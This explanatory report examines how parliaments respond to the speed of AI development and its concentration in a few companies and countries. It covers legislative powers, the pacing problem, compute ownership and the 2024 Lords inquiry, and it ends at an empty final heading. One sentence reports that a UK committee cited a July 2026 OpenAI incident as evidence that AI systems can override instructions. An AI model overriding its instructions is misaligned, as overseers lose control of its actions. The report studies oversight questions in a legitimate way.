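# How parliaments have responded to the speed of AI development and its concentration in a few companies and countries

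## What can a parliament do about a new technology?

A parliament, or legislature, is the assembly that makes a country's laws and checks its government. Many parliaments have taken up artificial intelligence (AI) in the last few years. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments, keeps an online register, *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), which had recorded activity in 68 countries by May 2026. The register counts seminars and draft bills as well as laws, so the figure is a better measure of interest than of regulation.

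In these bodies' publications, members repeatedly object that AI develops faster than they can make rules for it and that a handful of companies in two countries build the most capable systems. Both complaints are about the limits of a parliament's power.

### The ordinary powers

The UK Parliament's *What is the role of Parliament?* lists four functions: checking the work of the government, making and changing laws, debating current issues, and approving spending and taxes. AGORA, a website for people who work on parliamentary development, divides parliaments' work into lawmaking, oversight and representation.

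Each function gives members some influence over a new technology, and the IPU's register has examples. Colombia raised the penalties by law for identity fraud committed with AI in July 2025. An Austrian act of January 2024 set up an AI Service Centre, which advises public and private bodies. Oversight means examining, questioning and correcting the government and the bodies it regulates. In March 2025, Burkina Faso's transitional assembly had the responsible minister explain the country's progress with AI. Debate can spread an idea before anyone drafts a rule. At China's annual political meetings in March 2025, some participants called for a dedicated AI law. Control of money is less visible but matters a good deal, because a regulator needs a budget to hire people who understand the systems it inspects.

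Parliaments differ in how much of the law they write themselves. Some help draft laws, while others, according to AGORA, rely almost entirely on the government to draft and introduce them. In the United States only members of Congress can introduce a bill, whereas in Britain ministers introduce almost every important bill.

### Five ways to make one demand

Suppose a British member of parliament (MP) wants companies to notify the government before they train an AI model above a certain size. The MP could put this demand in five kinds of text, some much more likely than others to oblige companies to comply.

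The best chance of turning a demand into law is to persuade ministers to put it in a government bill. The UK Parliament's *What is a bill?* defines a bill as a proposal for a new law or for a change to an existing one. It becomes an Act, and so law, once the House of Commons and the House of Lords have agreed the text and the monarch has approved it. According to the UK Parliament's *Bill stages*, members of each House in turn debate the principle at second reading, change the text at the committee and report stages, and decide on the result at third reading. Ministers control most of the timetable and usually have a majority in the Commons. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, considers government bills virtually guaranteed to become law.

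An amendment is a change that a member proposes to a bill already under way. It has no force unless both Houses accept it, in which case it becomes part of the Act and binds companies as the rest does. The MP's difficulty is finding a government bill on a related subject and then winning a majority.

Failing that, the MP can bring a private member's bill, which is any bill from a member who is not a minister. It goes through the same stages as a government bill and has the same force if it passes. Members introduced more than 2,500 between 2010 and 2024, and 110 became law, or about one in 23, according to the Institute for Government's *Private members' bills*. The rate for MPs acting independently is lower, because government departments draft some of these bills and give them to backbenchers. The Commons normally sets aside 13 Fridays in a session for all private members' bills. An opponent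 can keep talking until time runs out unless 100 MPs vote to force a decision, and fewer than that usually attend on a Friday. If the notification scheme needed a new public body, the new spending would require a "money resolution", which only the government can move. Ministers could therefore stop the bill without voting against it. Members introduce these bills largely to make the case for a change and to press ministers to adopt it.

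The fourth option is to get a select committee, a standing group of MPs or peers that takes evidence and reports, to recommend the scheme. The recommendation doesn't change the law, but the House expects ministers to reply within two months, according to the UK Parliament's *Government response to the decision made by the Home Affairs Committee*. Even if ministers reject the scheme, their published reply gives reasons that members can challenge.

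Last, the MP could ask the whole House to pass a resolution in favour of the scheme. A Commons committee examined the force of such votes in 2019, after disputes over Brexit and other matters. Its chair, Sir Bernard Jenkin, reported the advice of the House's senior official that "Parliament can only change the law by the law." The UK Parliament's *Government should respect Commons resolutions, but they do not change the law* (2019) adds that ministers should engage with resolutions in good faith and answer them promptly, though how they respond is a matter of politics. The Institute for Government's *What is a motion?* describes two exceptions. Ministers have historically treated motions that demand papers from the government as binding, and an Act sometimes fixes a motion's effect in advance.

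Canada has the same rule. A ruling in the House of Commons' *Selected Decisions of Speaker Geoff Regan 2015* held that resolutions express opinion and do not order the government to act.

The European Parliament amends and votes on EU laws but has no direct right to propose them; that right belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive. Its members voted 420 to 117 to ask for that right, according to the European Parliament's *Time for Parliament to have a direct right of legislative initiative*. For now, they use "own-initiative" reports to ask the Commission for a proposal. The Commission must answer but need not agree, according to the EU Monitor's *Own-initiative procedure (INI)*. A European Parliament resolution calling for an AI law therefore does not create one and might not lead to one.

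### Assemblies that can only recommend

A national legislature, or the EU's institutions acting together, can order a company to do something and punish it for refusing, at least if the company does business on their territory. An interparliamentary assembly, whose members come from several parliaments, can only make recommendations and sometimes require a reply.

The IPU, founded in 1889, is the oldest and widest of these bodies. Its Assembly meets twice a year and, under Article 12 of the IPU's *Statutes and Rules* (2024), debates questions and "makes recommendations". Under Article 7, member parliaments have a duty to put the resolutions before their own chambers, pass them to their governments and report back on the results. The Statutes take away the votes of a parliament that owes two full years of dues, but Article 7 attaches no penalty to ignoring a resolution.

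The wording of the IPU's resolutions and motions fits these powers. *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy* (2024), a resolution the Assembly adopted unanimously in October 2024, calls upon, urges and invites parliaments to act. *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026), a motion adopted in April 2026, presses parliaments to act on earlier recommendations and acknowledges that many of them struggle to keep up with the technology. The motion has less authority than the 2024 resolution because it was adopted by a standing committee rather than the whole Assembly.

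The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) has somewhat more leverage. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, and the Assembly's members sit in the parliaments of those states. The Assembly "has no power to pass binding laws", according to PACE's *The powers of the Assembly*, but the 46 governments must jointly reply to its recommendations. By its own count, it has also inspired about 40 per cent of the Council's more than 200 treaties, which bind the states that ratify them. An Assembly text can therefore lead to binding law, though the process is long and governments control it.

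The Assembly's recommendations go to governments, while its resolutions record its own decisions and views, as PACE's *Assembly public documents* sets out. Members vote only on the short draft text at the front of a report. The long explanatory memorandum that follows often contains the striking claims, but it carries only the authority of the rapporteur, the member who prepared it.

### Frontier models and the companies that build them

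The AI systems that worry legislators most are frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts using large amounts of text and other data. An unchanged model can leave the frontier within months as more capable models appear.

Training a frontier language model takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. For years the most dependable way to get a better model has been to use more compute and data. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *Trends in AI* that the compute used to train these models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them about three and a half times a year. At fivefold a year, compute grows 25-fold in two years, roughly the time it takes to build one of the largest data centres. The biggest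 known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, AI chips made by the American company Nvidia. Centres on this scale need nearly a gigawatt of power, about what a million American homes use.

AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments rather than final training runs, and they need more to serve their customers. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) treats compute as the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. A company with less compute can copy other companies' methods or train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for some, but not all, of a tenfold shortage of compute, and admits that the evidence is patchy.

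In late 2026 the leading AI models are American. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported scores from one widely used index, which combines many tests into a single score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first among public models with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, behind OpenAI, Google and Meta as well. The number of companies at the frontier depends on the definition. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies and a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers.

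Those developers include large technology groups such as Alibaba and ByteDance and younger companies such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Most of them release their best models with open weights, which anyone can download, so nobody can recall a model after its release.

Estimates of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones vary somewhat with the test. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at about six and a half months across dozens of tests, even though the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, and by six to seven months in hacking and other cyber skills in October. Tom's Hardware suggests that tighter American controls on chips and on distillation could widen the gap to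 nine months. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently found Chinese models behind, even as American commentators kept saying that China was catching up.

### Pace and concentration

The complaint about *pace* is that AI systems gain new abilities faster than a parliament can inquire, legislate and review. The IPU's invitation to a parliamentary conference in Kuala Lumpur in November 2025, *The Role of Parliament in Shaping the Future of Responsible AI* (2025), opens with the "unprecedented speed and scale of AI development". The complaint about *concentration of capability* is that a few companies in a few countries hold the computing power, data, staff and models at the leading edge.

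The IPU's 2024 resolution contains a version of each grievance. Its members were concerned at how slowly the world was producing rules, and alarmed that big technology companies had lobbied to shape those rules and keep control of training data. The two grievances appear a few lines apart and are easy to mistake for one.

Speed and concentration can each be a problem without the other. If a single firm owned all of a country's water mains, members could take as long as they liked over a law, because pipes hardly change from one decade to the next. But the country could not do without the firm, and only the firm would know what condition the pipes were in. Synthetic drugs present the problem of speed. Thousands of small producers make them, and none has any particular hold over the legislature, but chemists can alter a molecule soon after a ban and sell something the law does not mention.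 Inspection rights and price controls would help with the water firm but not with the drugs, while a quicker procedure for adding substances to the banned list would help only with the drugs.

AI is developing quickly and is concentrated in a few companies and countries, and a remedy for one problem can make the other worse. An open-weight model reduces the leading companies' control, because a university or a small business can run it without their permission. But it also shortens the time before an ability recently confined to a few companies is available to anyone, and there is then no owner whom a parliament could order to withdraw it.

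Parliaments have set out their positions on these issues in Acts, bills, committee reports and the government replies to them, and in the resolutions and declarations of interparliamentary bodies. Adopting any of these does not put its proposals into effect, even when a bill wins a large majority. In April 2024 Bahrain's upper house, the Shura Council, unanimously approved an AI law of 38 articles. Brazil's Senate approved a broad AI bill that December, and Chile's lower house passed one in October 2025. According to the IPU's register as updated in May 2026, all three still needed approval from the other chamber, and none had yet placed a duty on any company.

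## Why do parliaments say that the speed of AI weakens their oversight?

When the IPU last updated its register, Bahrain's AI bill had been waiting two years for the other chamber. In that time, the leading companies replaced the models they were selling several times. Members of many parliaments now see this lag as a general problem. In the IPU's *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025), more than 200 parliamentarians and parliamentary staff from 65 countries warned of a "widening gap" as AI moves further ahead of the institutions and rules meant to govern it. That phrase covers several different complaints, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

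### What members say goes wrong

One complaint is that laws are out of date by the time they take effect. Deborah Bergamini (2026), an Italian member of the Council of Europe's assembly, writes in *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* that attempts to regulate digital technology are in constant danger of becoming "prematurely obsolete".

Laws can fail to keep up with AI, as Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 shows. It applies to three types of service: platforms where users post to one another, search engines and pornography sites. A chatbot that talks privately to one person may be none of these. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that some uses of chatbots and image generators did not fall squarely within it. He called the pace of change Ofcom's biggest challenge,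 according to the hearing transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). The EU also had to rework its AI Act before adopting it, because the Commission had drafted the proposal before ChatGPT existed.

AI bills are more likely than most to become outdated. A tax bill usually amends an older tax law, but the IPU's President, Tulia Ackson, told a workshop in March 2024 that parliaments had to build a framework for AI "almost from scratch", according to the IPU's memorandum on that year's resolution. They therefore have to begin by defining the technology, and such definitions soon go out of date.

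Members also object that they learn what a model can do only after its release. At the February hearing, Baroness Chakrabarti asked three British regulators whether any of them could approve or refuse a new AI product in advance, and none could. She compared AI with medicines, which companies can't sell in any developed country without a regulator's approval. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, depends on developers' cooperation and can't demand access to a model before or after release, as Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* points out. So if members ask about a model's dangers before its release, no official has the right to obtain the answer.

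Some parliamentarians also point to a gap in knowledge between legislators and the AI industry. Lajos Oláh, deputy speaker of Hungary's parliament, told a summit in Delhi that AI's inner workings are "not understood by the vast majority of the population, including many politicians", according to The Tribune's *Democracy cannot function in absence of accountability* (2026). The Canadian MP Michelle Rempel Garner, who helped draft the IPU's 2024 resolution, complained at the IPU's assembly in April 2026 that industry leaders largely control the debate about regulation. She said that models had worked like a fast automatic search until late 2024 and could now reason, correct their own mistakes and make long-term plans (Aydın, 2026, *PAB 152. Genel Kurulu'nda "Yapay Zeka Konusunda Parlamenter Yetkinin Uygulanması" oturumu yapıldı*). By her account, a member last briefed in 2024 has an outdated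 picture of the technology.

Parliaments often have to rely on AI companies for the knowledge they lack. All four witnesses at the second of the three hearings held by Bergamini's committee worked for AI companies: two for OpenAI, one for Palantir and one for Mistral AI. Parliaments would still depend on the companies if AI development slowed, because the companies would still hold the test results. Speed makes this dependence worse because members have to keep relearning the subject.

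The last complaint is that harm can spread before a committee meets. Bergamini argues that anyone can now produce false content quickly and cheaply, while rebutting it takes time and money and often fails. Oláh fears elections in which "manipulation becomes cheaper and faster than defending against it". Bergamini's main example is Romania, where the Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election, held on 24 November 2024, after reports of manipulation on social media, probably by a foreign power. She describes the methods as digital and does not say how much AI contributed. The court acted in time to affect the result, whereas a parliamentary inquiry could only have established afterwards what had happened.

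Regulators and ministries have these troubles too. *Parliaments and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper published by the UN Development Programme (UNDP) in October 2026, says the speed and scale of AI development are testing "all governance institutions". But a parliament can lose influence to its own government as well as to the companies. The two rapporteurs of the IPU's 2024 resolution complained that governments too often negotiate internationally on AI without consulting their legislatures, which must then put the results into law. When events move fast, ministers can at least sign a statement or open talks the same week.

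### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Academics had described much of this problem before today's chatbots existed. In 2011 Gary Marchant, an American law professor, wrote about a "pacing problem", the growing gap between new technologies and the law that governs them. He argued that the gap grows because many legal frameworks assume that technology stands still, and because the legislatures, regulators and courts that could update them have become slower. On his account, rules written for a particular technology will become less effective at governing it, and the gap will keep growing unless the law acquires some way of updating itself.

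The British scholar David Collingridge identified a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can still change it easily but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car. An early British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

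The two ideas lead to different advice. If parliaments are simply slow, faster procedures would help. But Collingridge's dilemma would affect even a parliament that could legislate in a week, because its members would still be guessing at the technology's effects. He recommended preferring decisions that are easy to reverse and keeping the ability to change a technology after it has spread. Open-weight models are hard to reconcile with this advice, since nobody can recall them once they are released.

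Britain's experience with live facial recognition fits Collingridge's prediction about waiting. Mary-Ann Stephenson of the Equality and Human Rights Commission told the February hearing that the technology was first used in 2016 and that the government was only now looking into regulating it. The Kuala Lumpur conference declared that parliaments could still shape the future of AI, but that the "window of opportunity may not remain open for long". Margareta Cederfelt, a Swedish member, however, told the IPU's April meeting that it is never too late to act.

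### One report and the models it describes

The complaint can be tested against the timeline of Bergamini's own report. The Assembly referred the subject to its political affairs committee on 24 June 2024 and published her report on 2 June 2026, just over 23 months later. The table shows the committee's progress alongside scores on ARC-AGI, a series of tests by the ARC Prize Foundation. The tests consist of unfamiliar puzzles that people can generally solve but a model cannot solve by recalling its training data. Each version is harder than the last, so scores on different versions are not comparable.

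| Date | The Assembly | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Refers the subject to committee | GPT-4o, one of the best models, scores about 5% on the first ARC-AGI |
| March 2025 | First hearing, with an academic | |
| May–June 2025 | Second hearing, with AI companies | OpenAI's o3 scores 3% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| December 2025 | Last hearing, with a lawyer from a non-profit group | |
| March 2026 | | ARC-AGI-3 appears; leading models score under 1% |
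| June 2026 | Publishes the report | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 a week later |
| November 2026 | | GPT-6.2 Astra scores 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 |

François Chollet's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the figure for GPT-4o, and the foundation's papers give the scores from 2025 and March 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported the November results. In these, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard test setup, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

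METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Its 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that the longest software tasks the best models could complete half the time had doubled in length about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the length would have grown about tenfold while the Assembly prepared one report.

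Bergamini wrote that current AI is "narrow", meaning that it performs specific, limited tasks under instruction. She contrasted it with a possible future "general" AI, which could apply what it had learned to different contexts and match human abilities. Her description of current AI was already doubtful in June 2024, when a single model could translate a contract, write a computer program and explain a poem. The EU's AI Act, adopted that year, had a separate category for general-purpose models.

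The other half held up better. In March 2026 people could solve every ARC-AGI-3 environment and the best models almost none, which showed that models failed to cope with new contexts. By November that evidence had largely gone, but models still fell short of people in other ways. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task drawn from Epoch's own work. So by the end of 2026 "narrow" was the wrong word, but "general" in Bergamini's sense was still too strong.

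Her report also contains evidence against the label. She cites research suggesting that AI persuades people better than humans do, and says that Anthropic's Mythos model apparently outperforms humans at finding security flaws. She objects that Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected organisations, putting companies and even government bodies without access at a disadvantage. A week after the report came out, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

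The mistake has little effect on the recommendations, since a right to redress or a law against monopolies is useful whether models are narrow or not. The label does affect Bergamini's priorities, because she uses it to separate threats that are "very real" from the hypothesis of an AI beyond human control. The technology did not cause all of the delay. More than eight months passed between the referral and the first hearing, and almost six between the last hearing and publication.

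The British human rights committee was quicker, but its inquiry still took nearly 14 months, long enough for about two of METR's doublings. It opened on 25 July 2025, according to the UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2025). The committee heard its last witnesses on 25 February 2026 and reported on 14 September 2026. It did update its text after the hearings, citing a July 2026 security incident at OpenAI as evidence that AI systems can override instructions.

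### Has progress sped up in 2026?

Two days before the committee reported, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since the summer, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI*. Amodei has good information because he sees unreleased models, but his company's value depends on what people believe about those models.

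The strongest measurement comes from the record of pretraining loss that OpenAI published in November 2026. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates from these figures that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The usual formulas relating loss to computing power would have suggested a slowdown. The calculation rests on one company's models, tested on that company's own code, over less than a year. A given fall in loss also does not correspond to any particular ability, which is what legislators need to know about.

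Evidence on AI's hacking ability is mixed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model Mythos was about seven months ahead of Epoch AI's trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. One model ahead of the trend might be the start of faster progress or simply a good model.

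If progress has accelerated, more chips are probably not the only reason. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year in mid-2026, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Better methods, including AI's own contribution to research, may explain much of any acceleration. Progress is also hard for researchers to measure. Bergamini cites a Stanford University finding that AI's abilities are outpacing the benchmarks meant to measure them, and the jump in scores on ARC-AGI-3 within eight months of its launch is an example. Part of such a jump may reflect developers working on the kind of problem the test contains.

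On balance, the evidence suggests some acceleration in 2026, though nobody has established how much. The parliaments' argument holds even without it, because the older, slower rate of one doubling every seven months already means several doublings in the time it takes to pass an ordinary bill.

### Can the law stay still while the technology moves?

At the February hearing, William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, did not think the law had fallen behind. He argued that data protection law is "technology neutral" and has held up over time. A technology-neutral law sets duties according to what people do or cause, whatever tool they use. Data protection law applies whenever an organisation processes personal data, so a company that trains a model on such data must assess the risks and justify its choices, just as a company with a customer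 database must. Parliament does not need to amend the law when a better model comes out. According to Mondaq, the regulator accepted that AI raises complex problems but did not consider them "insurmountable under the current legislation".

The government makes a similar argument about AI as a whole. On 4 June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that most AI systems should be regulated where they are used because AI is a general-purpose technology (Parallel Parliament, 2026). By analogy, Parliament regulates the hospitals and kettles that use electricity, and does not pass a law for each new kind of generator.

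Malcolm's own evidence shows the limits of the argument. People have a right to have their personal data deleted, but developers cannot simply delete it from a trained model, so the regulator has to decide which filters or blocks are an adequate substitute. Collecting as little data as possible is a legal principle, but less data can make a model more biased. Malcolm also agreed that there were open questions about the models beyond the personal data in them.

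The committee's main reply was that existing duties apply mostly to organisations that use AI, and seldom to the developers who could fix a fault at its source. The Human Rights Act binds public authorities, while private companies do nearly all of the development. Making a law technology-neutral also does not create powers that Parliament never granted, such as the power to test a model before release. Yet the committee proposed a fairly technology-neutral Act itself, made up of principles, with the detail in codes of practice that are easier to revise. The two sides therefore agree more than it appears on how to write the law, but disagree over whether the present law covers the right people and applies early enough.

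Critics of the government also object to blaming speed because they say much of the delay is a choice. Stephenson told the committee that her commission's budget had been frozen at £17.1 million since 2012, which she described as a 35 per cent cut over the last ten years. The government had committed to discussing with regulators what capacity they would need for AI, but it never did so with hers. One of her examples of harm involved no new AI ability. The tax authority used AI to look for parents who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country, and in 63 per cent of those cases the family had not permanently left.

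The Commons Treasury Committee criticised a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance, according to SCL's *Treasury Committee says AI in financial services risk harms* (2026). Holmes (2026), a peer who has been promoting an AI bill since 2023, called for an end to that approach. According to TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*, Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, said that because the sector moves so fast, waiting means noticing the growing risks late. The deadline for ministers to answer his committee's report passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

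This objection is largely right about Britain, and it weakens the claim that parliaments are helpless. Speed is still a problem, because the harm from a year's delay depends on how much changes in that year. Collingridge's own reasoning also supports a case for waiting, since ministers who wait will know more. But they then need a way to change course once they have the evidence, and British regulators have no power to stop a product's launch.

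A more cautious objection is that rushing leads to bad law. A hastily drafted definition can cover harmless software and miss the next dangerous model, and small firms still have to comply with it. In the Lords debate, recorded by Parallel Parliament, one peer thought the first task was to make the machinery of government fit for purpose and wanted a cross-party committee of both Houses to take evidence before any AI bill. That would probably produce a better bill, but if the committee took as long as the human rights committee did, it would also delay the bill's first debate by over a year.

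The usual compromise is to put principles in an Act and details in codes. Regulators can revise a code without a new Act, which makes mistakes easier to correct, in line with Collingridge's argument. But members then leave the details to regulators and ministers, whose work they must check with the same limited time and knowledge. Codes can also be slow to arrive. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act of 2025 requires the Information Commissioner's Office to write a code on automated decisions, but in February 2026 Malcolm told the committee that he was still waiting for the government to lay the necessary regulations before Parliament.

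## Why do parliaments see the concentration of AI in a few companies as a problem for democracy?

Members of parliament use "concentration", and related words such as "dominance" and "oligopoly", for at least five conditions, and they argue that each weakens elected bodies in a different way. One is parliaments' reliance on AI companies for information, which revising codes faster would not end.

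### What members mean by concentration

In its most familiar sense, concentration means market power, which a company has when its customers cannot easily go elsewhere. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee predicted in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) that the winners of the AI race would hold "unprecedented power to shape commercial practices and access to information". The harm to a parliament is indirect. If two or three chatbots answer most of a country's questions about politics, their owners' choices affect voters before any member of parliament has spoken on an issue, and voters cannot remove those owners at an election.

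Control of compute and data is a separate concern, because a company can have it without selling a chatbot to anybody. In a resolution based on Bergamini's report, which the Council of Europe's Assembly adopted on 24 June 2026, members warned that whoever holds the datasets, energy grids, computing capacity and skilled staff could gather "dangerous concentrations of power". The resolution passed by 91 votes to 3, according to the record of the vote. Control of chips also affects who can check a model. The Lords committee heard that the cost of computing was putting research on large language models out of universities' reach, and parliaments find many of their independent witnesses at universities.

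A country can also depend on foreign suppliers for AI. Bergamini warned that states with control of AI infrastructure could selectively "shut down" the services that other countries use, as an instrument of foreign policy. In *Science diplomacy* (2026), the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited the US government's decision to put export controls on Anthropic's latest models. According to Computer Weekly, the controls effectively barred anyone who was not a US citizen. The MPs concluded that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access, as quoted in Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). British MPs can question their own ministers about such a decision, but the US officials who made it answer to Congress and the President.

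Some members of parliament are more worried about companies' influence over policy. A parliament can keep all its formal powers and still use them badly if the industry has supplied the definitions, the technical advice and the list of options. This is regulatory capture, in which firms end up shaping the rules that govern them.

The last meaning is private knowledge, which covers the companies' training data and test results. The Commons business committee, which called for an AI safety law in November 2026, heard that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Secrecy can also weaken an existing law. The Society for Computers & Law's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026) explains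 that when the Lords committee returned to AI and copyright in March 2026, it blamed the threat to creators on widespread unlicensed use of their work and limited transparency, rather than on outdated law. Authors have the right to object to copying, but they cannot easily use it without knowing what a company copied.

Bergamini gave two reasons why ordinary accountability works poorly here. The largest technology companies have more money than many states, and they operate across borders, so no single legislature can oversee a whole company.

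### How concentrated is AI?

Chip manufacturing is the most concentrated part of the AI industry. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to the research institute Stanford HAI (2026). Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei, China's main alternative, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

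Ownership of the chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its data do not capture every owner, so the exact share is uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, mostly in chips of its own design. Catching up is very expensive. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the biggest cloud companies would make $770 billion in capital investments in 2026.

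The companies that build the leading models are a partly different group. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of them were using in December 2025, measured in the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Developer | Best estimate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
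| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These estimates add up to about 6.1 million. Stanford HAI put the world total at 17.1 million, so the five were using a little over a third of it, if the two figures describe roughly the same date. Epoch AI also concludes that the leading developers do not use most AI compute, but thinks they may use a much larger share within a few years. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. They rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and Google competes with both of them.

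The United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models, according to Dror Poleg's charts of Epoch AI's database of notable models. The database leaves out many models, but other measures also show this concentration. As of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large AI computing clusters and China had 15 per cent, by Epoch AI's count.

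Revenue figures are harder to turn into market shares. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion in its November 2026 securities filing, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI's revenue was reportedly $10 billion. The gap is partly because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full. Both companies made operating losses that quarter, which one would not expect of a company with a secure monopoly.

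Customers also have more choice than the ownership of chips suggests. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) uses data from OpenRouter, an American service that passes users' requests to different AI models. In August 2026, 60 per cent of the American traffic it handled went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. The 60 per cent figure may overstate the national share, because people who use a routing service are probably more inclined than most to shop around. But it also leaves out companies that run open-weight models on their own machines.

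The complaint about market power is the weakest of the five, at least for now, because a company has limited power over customers who can switch to rivals charging a thirtieth of its price. The evidence for concentration in chips and data centres is much stronger. The complaint about foreign dependence is also well supported, because a government has already cut off access.

### The Lords inquiry of 2024 and what followed

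The Lords committee took evidence in late 2023, about a year after the release of ChatGPT. It found the future of competition uncertain, but thought that a few large models might come to underlie many smaller ones. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a company known for releasing open models, told members that governments had done too little about digital competition in the past and had ended up with "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers". The committee asked the government to make competition in AI an explicit policy aim, but did not want ministers to favour either open or closed models.

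The committee warned more firmly about regulatory capture, calling the risk "real and growing". It said companies could lobby for rules that suit them, or officials who lack technical knowledge could rely on a few private experts and adopt the industry's assumptions without anyone intending it. Members noted that public bodies had little AI expertise and that witnesses wanted closer links with industry, including staff exchanges. They also cited a press report that large technology companies were funding the salaries of US congressional staff who worked on AI policy.

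Some of the strongest evidence came from witnesses with a stake in the outcome. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, warned against a "government-protected cartel" that would use speculative claims of risk to escape competition. The firm invests in young AI companies, which would gain from lighter rules. The committee recognised that its witnesses' interests shaped their arguments, and it made modest recommendations. It asked the government to measure how new policies affect competition, have outsiders challenge its plans, train officials and publish draft technical standards for consultation.

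The committee also examined the appointment of Ian Hogarth, who had invested in AI businesses, as chair of the government taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Hogarth agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built the most capable models. The committee stressed that there was no suggestion of a link between his investments and any change of policy. But it objected that the public could not see what arrangements he had made, or when he would complete them. It recommended a public statement within six months of any such appointment.

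Peers debated the report in November 2024 (House of Lords, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024). Baroness Stowell, who had chaired the inquiry, welcomed the department's decision to publish its senior figures' conflicts of interest. She again asked ministers to make open competition an explicit objective, as her committee had nine months earlier. She also objected to the technology secretary's suggestion that governments should treat the largest technology companies like nation states, and wanted ministers to deter the companies' bad behaviour, "not defer to it".

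Concern has since extended to people who leave government for industry. In September 2026 the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote that she was concerned that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had accepted a global lobbying role. The Lords proposals dealt with people who bring private interests into government and would have done little about those who take knowledge gained there to industry.

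One of the committee's forecasts was that open models would multiply over three years but not overtake the best closed ones on broad tests. With two months of that period left, the forecast has held up well, and the best open-weight models are still about four months behind.

### What parliaments propose to do about it

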